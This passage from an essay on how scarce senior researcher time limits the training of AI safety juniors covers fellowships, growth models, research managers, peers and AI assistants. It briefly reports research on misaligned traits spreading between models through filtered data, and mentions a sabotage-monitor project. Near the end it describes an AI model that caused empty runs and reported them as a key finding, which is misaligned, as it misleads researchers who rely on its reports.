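| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors at MATS nearly doubled each year, while the number of fellows grew by about 40% a year. MATS could have had even more mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 fellows. In the online discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a MATS director writes that the share of mentor applicants accepted fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

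SPAR, a part-time remote programme that Kairos runs, has grown in much the same way. It offered more than 80 mentored projects in autumn 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous round (SPAR, 2025), and more than 130 the following spring. Kairos now expects to accept well over 500 juniors in a single round.

Not all of these mentors are seniors in the sense used here. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or someone who has been through MATS. Many such people can run a project but would still want help choosing one. The fall in MATS's acceptance rate doesn't prove that its mentors got better, because it may only mean that more people applied, as a commenter in the same discussion says about fellows. MATS also set its cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so some of the people it turned down may have been good mentors.

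The fall in fellows per mentor is also ambiguous, since it could mean that mentors are plentiful or that each one has less time to give. Some of the 2026 mentors share projects, with one leading and others joining meetings as needed, so the number of mentors probably overstates how much supervision is available.

Still, a fellowship takes very little senior time, which explains these numbers better than the idea that seniors have none to spare. At the MATS minimum of an hour a week, a twelve-week fellowship takes 12 senior hours per fellow. A review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026 put the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. If each of them got 12 hours, the total would be 24,000 to 30,000 hours, about what 12 to 14 full-time seniors work in a year.

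Employing all of these people would take far more senior time than the fellowship did. If each needs two hours of supervision a week for the three years after it, that comes to 312 senior hours per person, 26 times as many as the fellowship took. If 2,000 people a year arrived needing this much supervision, and each senior gave four hours a week to training, the field would need 3,000 seniors. It very likely has fewer, since MATS (2026) counts only 631 alumni in its whole history, and most of those are presumably still juniors.

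This overstates the demand, because some people leave the field and others do more than one fellowship. But it shows how fellowships can have more mentors than they need while employers have too few.

The spring review also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Whether this is evidence against a shortage of senior researchers depends on why the places stay empty. Senior time is still the limit if the next applicant would need too much of a mentor's time, but not if that applicant would be unlikely to do good research under any mentor.

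### An illustrative model

A simple model helps show how the intensity of supervision affects growth. Its numbers are illustrative guesses, not estimates of the real field.

Suppose each senior spends a fraction *f* of a 40-hour week training juniors, and each junior needs *h* hours of senior time a week for *T* years. A fraction *c* of juniors then become senior, and a fraction *d* of seniors leave each year.

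Take 100 seniors who each give 10% of their time, so *f* = 0.1. Together they provide 400 hours a week. If each junior needs two hours, they can train 200 juniors at once. With *T* = 3, a third of those, about 67, finish each year, and with *c* = 0.3, 20 of them become senior. If *d* = 0.05, five seniors leave, so the group grows from 100 to 115. In general:

yearly growth = 40*fc* ÷ (*hT*) − *d*

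At 15% a year, the number of seniors doubles in about five years. If each junior instead needs ten hours a week, or two hours of pairing every working day, the same 100 seniors can train only 40 juniors. Four of them become senior each year while five seniors leave, so the field slowly shrinks.

| Senior hours per junior per week | Juniors in training per 100 seniors | New seniors per year | Yearly growth |
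|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 35% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 15% |
| 5 | 80 | 8 | 3% |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | −1% |

The same result is easier to see over a career. A senior with a 5% chance of leaving each year stays for 20 years on average and spends 4,160 hours on training. If each junior gets two hours of a senior's time a week, producing one new senior takes 1,040 hours, including time spent on juniors who never become senior. The average senior therefore trains four others before leaving. At ten hours a week, producing one new senior takes 5,200 hours, so the average senior leaves without having trained a replacement. The break-even point is eight hours a week.

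The table holds *c* and *T* fixed, although pairing is meant to improve both. For ten hours of pairing a week to produce as much growth as two, *c* ÷ *T* would have to rise fivefold, for example if 60% of juniors became senior in 1.2 years instead of 30% in three. None of the experiments on sales agents, teachers or programmers found an effect close to that size, but none measured time to independence.

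Pairing doesn't have to last for the whole of a junior's training, however. If a senior pairs with a junior for an hour each working day for the first twelve weeks, then drops to two hours a week, this adds only 36 hours to the 312 that light supervision takes. Growth falls from 15% to about 13%. The pairing makes up the difference if the junior becomes senior about four months sooner, or if the chance of becoming senior rises from 30% to about 33.5%, which is much easier to achieve than the improvement needed to justify pairing throughout.

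The formula slightly overestimates growth when growth is fast. When the intake rises every year, most juniors are near the start of their training, so fewer than a third finish each year. Allowing for this lowers the growth rate from 15% to about 12%, at which doubling takes about six years.

### Are these values plausible?

SPAR mentors commit between two and ten hours a week, so four hours is within the usual range for seniors who mentor, though the average over all seniors may be lower. Two hours per junior also looks reasonable. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group that hosts MATS fellows, asks its mentors to meet each fellow for at least an hour a week and says that two to three hours is not uncommon. Its fellows also spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, which must take some of the seniors'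 time too.

Three years is longer than any fellowship, and finishing a fellowship doesn't make someone senior. MATS lasts about three months, and some fellows get an extension of six to twelve months. Some employers in the MATS interviews said that three months was often too short even to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

The value of *c* is the hardest to estimate. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. People can stay in the field without becoming senior, so this is closer to an upper limit on *c* for MATS alumni than an estimate of it. If 75% stay, *c* = 0.3 means that two in five of them become senior. MATS also picks its fellows from a very large pool, so the figure for all fellowships could well be lower.

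Fellowships may not aim at seniority as defined here, which includes choosing research questions. The MATS director says that mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments well. The share of fellows with a strong bent for new research directions seems to have fallen, though their number has generally grown with the cohorts. A critic in the discussion says that the median participant has become worse and that half couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The director disputes this and points to rising mentor ratings and coding scores. These measures could rise without *c* rising, because a high coding score is weak evidence that someone can choose a project. A mentor in the same discussion adds that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, even when the mentor would prefer them to spend the time thinking.

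There seems to be no good public estimate of *d*, the share of seniors who leave each year. It matters a good deal when growth is slow. At five hours per junior, the field grows by 3% a year if 5% of seniors leave each year, but shrinks by 2% a year if 10% do.

### Seniors from elsewhere, and differences between juniors

The model's largest omission is that a field can hire seniors it did not train. If ten experienced people join for every 100 seniors each year, growth rises by ten percentage points whatever the value of *h*. Even a field whose seniors spend ten hours a week on each junior would then grow by 9% a year.

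This is probably part of how AI companies have grown so fast. *AI safety undervalues founders* says frontier AI companies grow by a factor of two to three each year, "apparently unconcerned by dilution". A company can't triple in one year by training people if the training takes three years. The number of MATS mentors has also grown far faster than the model allows, so most of the new mentors must have already had the experience or become mentors well before they would count as senior here.

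Alignment research can copy this only up to a point. A good machine learning researcher from another field can run a project on the first day, but may take a while to learn which questions matter and which results to distrust. In the model, such researchers would be juniors with a short *T*. If they needed only a year, growth at two hours of supervision a week would be 55% instead of 15%. So recruiting experienced researchers from other fields may increase growth more than any change in how seniors supervise beginners, if enough of those researchers want to come.

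Juniors also differ, but the model treats them all alike. Seniors who train 40 people instead of 200 can choose the most promising 40, which is one reason programmes are so selective. If choosing well raised *c* from 0.3 to 0.6, ten hours a week would give growth of 3% instead of a slight decline. That is still far below the 15% from light supervision of the larger group.

### Whether training pays back in time

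Training takes senior time now and returns it later. A junior who gets two hours of senior time a week for three years uses 312 senior hours. If the junior has a 30% chance of becoming a senior who works 2,080 hours a year, the expected return is 624 senior hours a year, starting at the end of year three. The expected return would equal the time spent three and a half years after training begins. At ten hours a week, it would take five and a half years.

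People who expect advanced AI soon may find that too slow. If AI systems will do most alignment research within three years, or if the most dangerous period will be over by then, a senior who starts training a beginner today gets nothing back in time. On this view, seniors should do more research themselves and less training, or train only juniors who are close to independence. A junior with a 60% chance of becoming senior in six months takes up 52 hours of senior time, at two hours a week, and makes up for them about two weeks after becoming senior.

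If pairing could get 60% of juniors to seniority in 1.2 years, the field would grow no faster than with light supervision, but it would recover the hours spent on training after 1.7 years instead of 3.5. So the argument doesn't count against pairing itself, and people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason than others to want evidence on how much pairing speeds up training.

Kairos once worried that early-career people would take too long to become useful, because it estimated that even the best needed one to three years to have an impact. Based on its own experience, it now puts this at five to nine months. But the new estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth of those in SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start work on AI safety at once. They may be arriving sooner without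 learning any faster, and having an impact requires less than being able to train someone else.

Some juniors produce useful research before their training ends. Fellows at Anthropic studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up traits from another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. A model that prefers owls can generate plain number sequences, and a second model trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour can spread the same way, even after careful filtering, if both models started from the same base model. This is a valuable result for a fellowship project, but a company will advertise its best projects, and a typical first project probably achieves much less.

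The model leaves out this kind of output, and including it considerably changes how soon a junior makes up for the senior time spent on them. A junior's 40-hour week is worth ten senior hours at *p* = 4 and five at *p* = 8. Light supervision takes two hours a week, so a junior whose work is sound more than makes up for it each week. A beginner whose results need redoing doesn't, at least for the first few months. With ten hours of pairing a week, the junior's work just covers the senior's time at *p* = 4 and covers half of it at *p* = 8, not counting what the senior contributes to the project while pairing. The junior can make up the rest only by becoming senior while there is still research for them to do.

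## How organisations ration senior time

Organisations that are short of senior time can admit fewer juniors, limit the hours seniors spend with each, concentrate those hours at one stage of a project, or have juniors ask for help only when they are stuck. Most fellowships combine several of these methods.

### Admitting the juniors who need least help

Selection saves senior time because there are fewer juniors to supervise and each needs less supervision. A review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026 found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says it accepts about 3%, and its post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* says rates below 5% are very common. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, a rate of 5.5%.

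For its main technical track, MATS gave research skills half the weight in an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the work they were applying to do. A physicist who scored 90 for research would end up with 54, below a weaker researcher who scored 60 in exactly the right area. The multiplier makes sense if the aim is to save mentors' time over the next twelve weeks, but it could exclude experienced researchers from other fields, whose work may justify that time soonest.

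Selection also uses senior time. Language models did the early screening at MATS, but mentors still had to rank the 1,059 applicants who reached the last stage in summer 2026. If each applied to three mentors, and a mentor spent 15 minutes on each application, the ranking would have taken about 794 hours. That is 6.6 hours per offer, more than half of the 12 hours that a fellow gets at the MATS minimum. The three mentors and the 15 minutes are guesses, and some mentors presumably delegate the reading. Still, more careful selection could easily use up a good part of the hours it is meant to save.

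The main loss is the promising people programmes turn away. SPAR's *Advice for applying* says that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between those they accept and reject can be small. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five, so an applicant's chances also depended on which mentor they wanted to work with.

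SPAR's acceptance rates give a rough idea of how much luck affects who gets a place. Among applicants, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If each application were an independent draw at the first group's odds per application, someone who applied to eight projects would have about a 52% chance of getting a place. The actual rate was much lower, which suggests that mentors partly agree about who is strong and that the same people keep missing out. People who apply widely may also write hastier applications.

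Some rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. Little is known about what happens to those who don't reapply. An audit of 17 talent programmes, summarised alongside *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, found that none had published any follow-up of the people it rejected.

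A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that programmes turn away many people as good as those they accept. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants and still offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it later accepts. It probably wouldn't do this if it already had more good candidates than it could use. When mentors' time is fixed, admitting one more junior means displacing another or giving everyone less of that time. The loss from a wrong rejection is then the difference between the rejected person and the one who took the place, plus any work the field loses if the rejected person gives up on it.

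Selection also decides who works with whom. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer from MATS for summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream (a research agenda with its own mentors) and 26 joined their second or third choice. Mentors ranked applicants by strength, so the process, unlike the Tennessee programme for teachers, did not match fellows with mentors according to the fellows' weaknesses.

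### Limits on mentors' hours

After choosing its juniors, a programme can limit how much senior time each one gets. MATS sets a minimum per junior, which its *Frequently asked questions* still lists as an hour a week for the winter 2027 cohort. SPAR instead lets mentors choose a weekly total and decide how many juniors share it. Anthropic promised weekly research meetings when it launched its Fellows Program. Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, also promises one meeting a week with a senior expert, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

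| Programme | Cohort | Mentor's time | Juniors per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Winter 2027 | At least 1 hour a week for each fellow | About 1.2 in summer 2026 |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | 2 to 10 hours a week in total | Each mentor decides |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | One meeting a week | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows | January 2027 | "Close mentorship", no hours stated | Not stated |
| Constellation (Astra) | September 2026 | One meeting a week | Not stated |

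None of these programmes promises pairing. SPAR and Constellation use the word to mean matching a junior with a mentor. Some mentors may well pair informally, but others rule out part of it. One biosecurity mentor at MATS, whose expertise is in strategy and policy, warns applicants "I will not debug code" and offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays.

Mentors at MATS can also meet its minimum in quite different ways. According to MATS, in summer 2026 the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy scheduled an hour a week for all his fellows together, while another mentor offered each fellow an hour alone plus a two-hour group meeting. The second mentor's fellows would spend three times as long with a senior researcher.

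SPAR's range is an even weaker guide to what a junior receives. Juniors work on SPAR projects part-time, for 5 to 20 hours a week. A mentor who gives six hours to three juniors, each working ten hours, provides one senior hour for every five junior hours. If the mentor gives two hours to four juniors who each work 20 hours, the ratio is one to 40, the same as the minimum at MATS. In autumn 2025, SPAR expected most mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, depending on how many juniors they took. A mentor at the top of either range could pair daily with at least two juniors.

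A strict limit wastes time mostly by making juniors wait. A junior who gets stuck at a random point in the week waits two and a half working days, on average, for the next weekly meeting. That is 20 junior hours if they have nothing else to do. If a 15-minute call would solve the problem, it would take the equivalent of two junior hours at *p* = 8, or six if the interruption also loses the senior half an hour of concentration. The call is worth making unless the junior has other useful work for most of the wait.

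Many mentors have evidently reached the same conclusion. Several at MATS answer messages within a day, and some let fellows arrange extra calls when they are stuck or want to brainstorm. The limits are therefore fairly flexible, but the extra time goes to juniors who know they need it and are willing to ask. The sales agent who would never have had the courage to approach her partner would probably have gained little from such an offer.

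### Giving more time at the start

A senior can also pair heavily for the first few weeks and then taper off, without spending more time in total. Two hours a week for twelve weeks comes to 24 hours. The same 24 hours would cover five hours of pairing a week for the first two weeks and a weekly meeting of about 85 minutes after that. The junior then gets corrections before bad habits spread through the project, and has ten weeks left to use what they learned.

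Public accounts of alignment teams that taper senior supervision are hard to find. MATS describes a milder version. Fellows work with increasing independence during the main programme, and about three quarters of them continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, in which MATS expects "high autonomy". The extension makes up about 60% of all the time that fellows spend at MATS. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement to get in, so the mentor decides after seeing twelve weeks of their work. However, the advertised meetings are the same length in the first week as in the last, so mentors seem to reduce how closely they direct the work rather than the hours they spend on it.

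Seniors also contribute a lot at the start by choosing the research question. In the stream that Anthropic leads at MATS, dozens of researchers pitched projects to the summer 2026 fellows, who had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Other mentors offer a short list or assign a direction. This is efficient, since a senior can describe a good question in a few minutes and a junior can work on it for months. But a fellow who picks from a list gets little practice at choosing questions. This kind of rationing probably produces better papers sooner, but also more people who still need someone else to set their direction.

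Starting with heavy pairing concentrates the load on seniors when several juniors arrive at once. MATS cohorts start on a single date, so a senior with four new juniors would spend 20 hours a week pairing for the first fortnight, compared with eight under a flat schedule. If the juniors started two weeks apart, the senior would pair for about nine hours in the busiest weeks. Programmes with several start dates a year could stagger them more easily. Anthropic, for instance, takes applications on a rolling basis.

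The first weeks may also be the wrong time for pairing, because a fellow who is still trying out projects may abandon the one the senior has just spent ten hours on. The senior who helped with the sabotage monitor would also have been much less useful before there was a suspicious result to look at.

A senior researcher can pair with a junior on only the hardest step of a project, if someone can tell which step that is. For an evaluation, a reasonable default is two sessions, one when the junior decides what to measure and another when the first results arrive. Both are easy to schedule in advance, whereas a session planned for when the work gets difficult depends on the junior noticing the difficulty.

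### Asking only when stuck

Under escalation, juniors try every problem first and bring seniors only what they can't solve. The standard analysis is Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers meet problems at random, some common and some rare. Learning to solve each kind takes effort, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn the rare ones. Frontline workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass what they can't solve to someone higher up. Every question takes up some of a specialist's time, even if the specialist can't answer it.

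The number of juniors one senior can support is then

senior hours available ÷ (problems per junior × share the junior can't solve × senior hours per question)

Suppose each junior meets 20 problems a week and can solve 80% of them, and each question takes a senior 15 minutes. Each junior then brings four questions a week, which take an hour of a senior's time, so a senior with ten hours a week can support ten juniors. If the juniors learn to solve 90% of their problems, the same senior can support 20. The quickest way to free up a senior's time is therefore to teach juniors how to solve the problems they most often bring.

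Escalation saves the most when a few kinds of problem make up most of the work and asking is quick compared with learning. It also suits situations where people can't tell who would know the answer, since otherwise they could go straight to the right expert instead of passing the problem along a chain. In Garicano's model, easier communication leads workers to learn less and ask more. In a research organisation, a senior who answers every message within minutes can support more juniors today but may slow their progress towards independence. The model does not include this loss because its workers never need to become specialists.

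Some teams already have an extra layer. One mentor at MATS expects fellows to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student from the mentor's group, who gives them feedback and help roughly every week. The two juniors at the Kennedy Space Center did something similar informally, by turning to each other before they went to Poff.

The method is weaker in research because junior researchers often don't know when they have failed to solve a problem, whereas workers in Garicano's model always do. Suppose a junior meets four problems a week that they can't solve, recognises three of them, and gets the fourth wrong without noticing. The senior spends 45 minutes on questions instead of an hour, and one wrong decision goes into the project every week. A junior who recognises only one of the four makes three unnoticed mistakes a week but uses just 15 minutes of senior time, and so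 looks to a busy senior like the most independent person in the group.

The senior can look for silent mistakes by checking decisions that the junior thought were settled. In the first case there are 17 of these a week, and one is wrong. If the senior checks two at random, for 15 minutes each, they find the mistake about 12% of the time. On average, they spend four and a quarter hours for each mistake found, equivalent to 34 junior hours at *p* = 8. Checking is a good use of time if a typical mistake would waste 400 junior hours, but a poor one if most would waste a day.

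Random checks are inefficient, though, and a senior can do better by deciding in advance what juniors must show them, however confident the juniors feel. For example, a senior could require that nobody builds on a headline number until a senior has looked at it. The junior with the sabotage monitor would never have escalated a score of 96%, since nothing seemed wrong, but under this rule the senior would have seen it anyway.

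Mentors can also start the conversation themselves. According to MATS, Conmy fairly often arranges extra meetings to check on his fellows, and another mentor spends the weekly hour going through the fellow's research log, which can include decisions the fellow didn't think worth raising.

### Who pays for the hours

Whether seniors have any time to ration depends on who pays for it. In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful only to the employer who provides it, such as learning a company's internal software, from general training, which is just as useful elsewhere. Other employers will pay a worker with general training what they are now worth, so the employer who trained them has to match that wage or lose them. Either way, the employer doesn't recover the cost of the training, so it has no reason to pay for it.

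Becker argues that the training can still happen if workers pay for it, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Too little training happens when workers can't afford this or don't know in advance what the training will be worth. Both problems seem likely for someone considering a first year in alignment research.

Much of what a junior learns by pairing, such as knowing when a score is too good, is useful at any AI company or research institute. An employer might therefore hold back on pairing even if pay didn't rise. Suppose that an hour of pairing each working day for twelve weeks, 60 hours in all, makes a junior more productive by the equivalent of 30 senior hours a year for four years. If the junior stays in the field, the field gets back 120 hours, twice what was put in. But if half of the trained juniors an organisation still has leave at the end of each year, as some of the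 engineers at the online retailer did after learning from their neighbours, the organisation gets back only about 56 hours on average, less than the 60 it put in.

The Anthropic Fellows Program looks like a counterexample. Anthropic says fellows mainly use open-source models and public tools. They could therefore apply most of what they learn anywhere, yet the company pays each fellow $3,850 a week and spends about $15,000 a month on their computing. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 over four months. Computing brings the total to about $125,000 per fellow, not counting mentors' time.

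In return, the company gets research and recruits. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. If recruitment were the only benefit, each hire would have cost up to about $360,000 in stipends and computing. That might be reasonable for a company competing for scarce researchers, since it has seen each of them work for four months before making an offer. Later economists, including Acemoglu and Pischke in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), argued that employers do pay for general training when they learn more than their rivals about which workers are good. Published papers weaken that advantage because other employers can read them.

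So an AI company may train more people than Becker's argument predicts, but it will tend to choose people it might want to hire and projects it wants done. It has less reason to spend 60 hours pairing with someone who will probably go to a small nonprofit or a government institute.

Charities that care about the whole field have a good reason to support mentoring that no single employer would, because they don't mind where the junior ends up working as long as the work is useful. MATS removes the financial obstacle to training for its fellows by giving them $1,600 a week, housing and travel, and by arranging their funding if they continue into the extension. But many of its mentors work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, which give up part of those mentors' working time and aren't necessarily compensated for it.

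A funder could offer to pay for those hours directly, but matching the senior's salary may not be enough. If a junior hour is priced at Anthropic's stipend, about $96, a senior hour is worth about $385 at *p* = 4 and $770 at *p* = 8, so 60 hours of pairing would cost about $23,000 or $46,000. A senior who earns $500,000 a year is paid only about $14,000 for 60 hours, so an employer who accepted that amount would lose by the arrangement.

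Even at the full price, a subsidy would move senior time from research to training without creating more of it in the short run. Any money spent on mentoring that the employer would have provided anyway, such as for fellows it hopes to hire, would be wasted. A subsidy is probably most justified for mentoring a junior who is likely to stay in the field but unlikely to join the mentor's organisation.

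## Replacing senior hours with research managers, peers and AI tools

A senior meeting with a junior may help plan the week, debug code, check whether a result holds and decide the project's next step. Only some of this needs a senior. Suppose a junior gets two hours of senior time a week, with 30 minutes for each of these four tasks. If other people or tools took over half of the planning and all of the coding help, the senior would spend 75 minutes instead of 120. In the growth model, that would raise yearly growth from 15% to 27%, provided that the same share of juniors still became senior, and just as quickly. If that share fell from 30% to 19%, the gain would disappear.

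The table gives a rough judgment of what each substitute can do.

| Task | Research manager | Another junior | Former fellow | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the week | Most of it | Some | Most of it | Some |
| Unblocking code | Little | A good deal | Most of it | Most of it |
| Checking results | Little | Slips, but not shared blind spots | A good deal | A good deal, if they rerun the code |
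| Choosing what to do next | Very little | Little | Some, on familiar topics | Many options, but weak at picking one |

### Research managers

A *research manager* supports a junior's planning, progress and writing but does not set the research direction. MATS tried this in autumn 2023 with Perez's fellows and adopted it more widely that winter. Until then, fellows could book optional sessions on planning and productivity with staff who rarely spoke to the mentors. A research manager met each fellow every week to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for the mentor, then sent the mentor a summary. Perez said these summaries provided "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins.

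At the end of the ten-week winter programme, fellows estimated that research management had given them an average of 21 extra productive hours, and mentors estimated that it had given them 8.9. The medians were 10 and 4 hours, so a few large estimates pulled up the averages. For a mentor with three fellows, 8.9 hours comes to about 18 minutes per fellow per week. Fellows said their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each of them, so the mentors gained back roughly a tenth of that time.

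Even this may overstate how many senior hours the managers replaced. Most mentors (57%) said they probably would not have given the same support themselves, so the managers were often providing help that fellows would otherwise have gone without. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on the fellows' feedback, which presumably took more senior time.

The managers' most useful contribution may have been hearing about problems early. A fellow who needs the mentor's endorsement for an extension has a reason to hide a bad week from the mentor, but less reason to hide it from a manager. One mentor said that without the manager, they would have noticed their fellow's doubts and dissatisfaction much later, if at all. This helps when juniors are reluctant to escalate problems themselves. It doesn't help much with mistakes the junior hasn't noticed, unless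 the manager knows enough to ask about them. When MATS asked mentors which skills their managers could develop, 40% suggested more research experience.

If each fellow takes two hours of a manager's week, including the meeting and the notes, one manager could support 15 fellows and still have ten hours for other work. The survey suggests this would be good value. MATS asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have accepted instead of the manager's help, and their answers totalled about $184,000. If a manager costs $30,000 for ten weeks, that would pay for six, or one for every nine of the 56 fellows who answered. But good managers may be scarce too. MATS Research heard in its late-2025 interviews that demand was growing for people who facilitate research and manage projects across organisations.

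The same answers give a rare estimate of *p*, the number of fellow hours that one senior hour is worth. Among people who gained productive hours, mentors valued each hour at $690 on average and fellows at $160, which makes *p* 4.3. That is close to the *p* = 4 in the worked example, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The managers provided benefits besides time, which inflates both dollar figures, and well-paid mentors may name larger sums for the same benefit. The survey also dates from early 2024, before AI agents could do much research work.

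### Other juniors

Nanda's training phase that winter shows how a senior can help train many people in a few hours. He admitted 30 people, who worked through research challenges together with a lot of pair programming and then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Ten of them went on to the fellowship, where the accepted pairs continued their projects. Nanda also did research live in front of the group. If all 30 attend, an hour-long session takes two minutes of senior time per person. Participants see some of the choices that a senior makes without thinking, as they would in a pairing session, but the senior doesn't see the choices they make in their own work.

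Across the whole winter programme, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part, and about 31% named their peers. Some of the value of peers must have come from friendships and contacts, but juniors can also teach each other a lot about tools, datasets and code that one of them has recently learned. The junior consultants did much better in pairs, without using any senior time. Juniors are probably less good at teaching each other judgment. Among the sales agents, weaker sellers gained only a little over a third as much from each other as from a strong partner.

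Two juniors also share blind spots. Suppose that 40% of the serious errors in a project are ones that no junior would recognise, and that each junior has an independent 50% chance of catching each remaining error. One junior then catches 30% of all serious errors, two catch 45%, three catch about 53%, and no number of juniors can catch more than 60%.

In the invented case of the sabotage monitor, a second junior might have asked about the order of the rows. But both would probably have accepted 84%, because neither knew what a model that small should score. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because juniors who have read the same tutorials and asked the same AI assistant will tend to miss the same things. Agreeing with each other may also make them more confident.

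Still, a second junior can make a senior's review more useful, because the senior spends less of it on errors a junior could have caught. After one junior has checked the work, 40 of the 70 remaining errors (57%) are ones only a senior would catch. After two juniors have checked it, the share rises to 40 of 55 (73%).

### Former fellows who become mentors

Former fellows can do more than peers because they have already finished a project, and they may remember better than a senior researcher which steps were confusing. In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the fellows' research plans against a written rubric. Alumni also led some of the weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, which went less well. About half of the fellows would have preferred fewer discussions, and many wanted stronger facilitators. Alumni leading an open discussion have to rely on their own judgment, without a rubric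 that includes some of a senior researcher's.

Suppose a senior gives three juniors two hours each per week. At *p* = 4, those six hours are equivalent to 24 junior hours. The senior could instead spend one hour a week with a former fellow, who gives each junior the two hours. If an hour of the former fellow's time is worth two junior hours, the senior's hour counts for 4 and the former fellow's seven hours, including the meeting with the senior, count for 14, a total of 18. At *p* = 8, the totals are 48 without the former fellow and 22 with one, so the extra layer saves more when seniors are scarcer.

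The calculation assumes that the former fellow's help is as good as the senior's, which often won't be true for choosing projects. The senior also hears about all three projects second-hand in a single hour, so one mistaken belief held by the former fellow could affect all of them.

But mentoring also teaches former fellows to supervise. Mentors that winter estimated that their mentoring ability had improved by 18% on average. The field is short of supervisors, so this improvement is useful even if the juniors would have learned slightly more from a senior researcher.

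### Whether juniors still learn when AI answers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn when an AI assistant can answer their coding questions. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

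The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

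The gap between people with and without AI was widest on debugging questions. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Juniors also need debugging skills to check an AI agent's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
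|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

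The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly what the developers without AI must have scored. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. But if the pattern is real, a junior who asks an assistant for explanations can get its help and still learn, though the work takes a few minutes longer.

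The experiment compared AI help with no help, so it can't show whether a senior would have taught the developers more. A senior who takes over and fixes the bug removes the same practice, though a good one would notice that the junior had stopped thinking. The quiz also came straight after the task and covered one library, so it is weak evidence about research judgment. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by now, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from agents, which require fewer questions from them. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how successive cohorts practise and finds a shift consistent with AI-assisted practice, but can't establish that AI caused it.

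Telling juniors not to use AI may not work either. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. A senior would probably do better to ask juniors to explain the code they hand in.

### How much of the research agents can do

Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, has tested how well AI models do its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round that tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing experiments and drafting short research reports. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

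*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. As with the unshuffled rows, a fault in the set-up looked like a result. A senior researcher who saw the empty runs would probably have found the cause within minutes.

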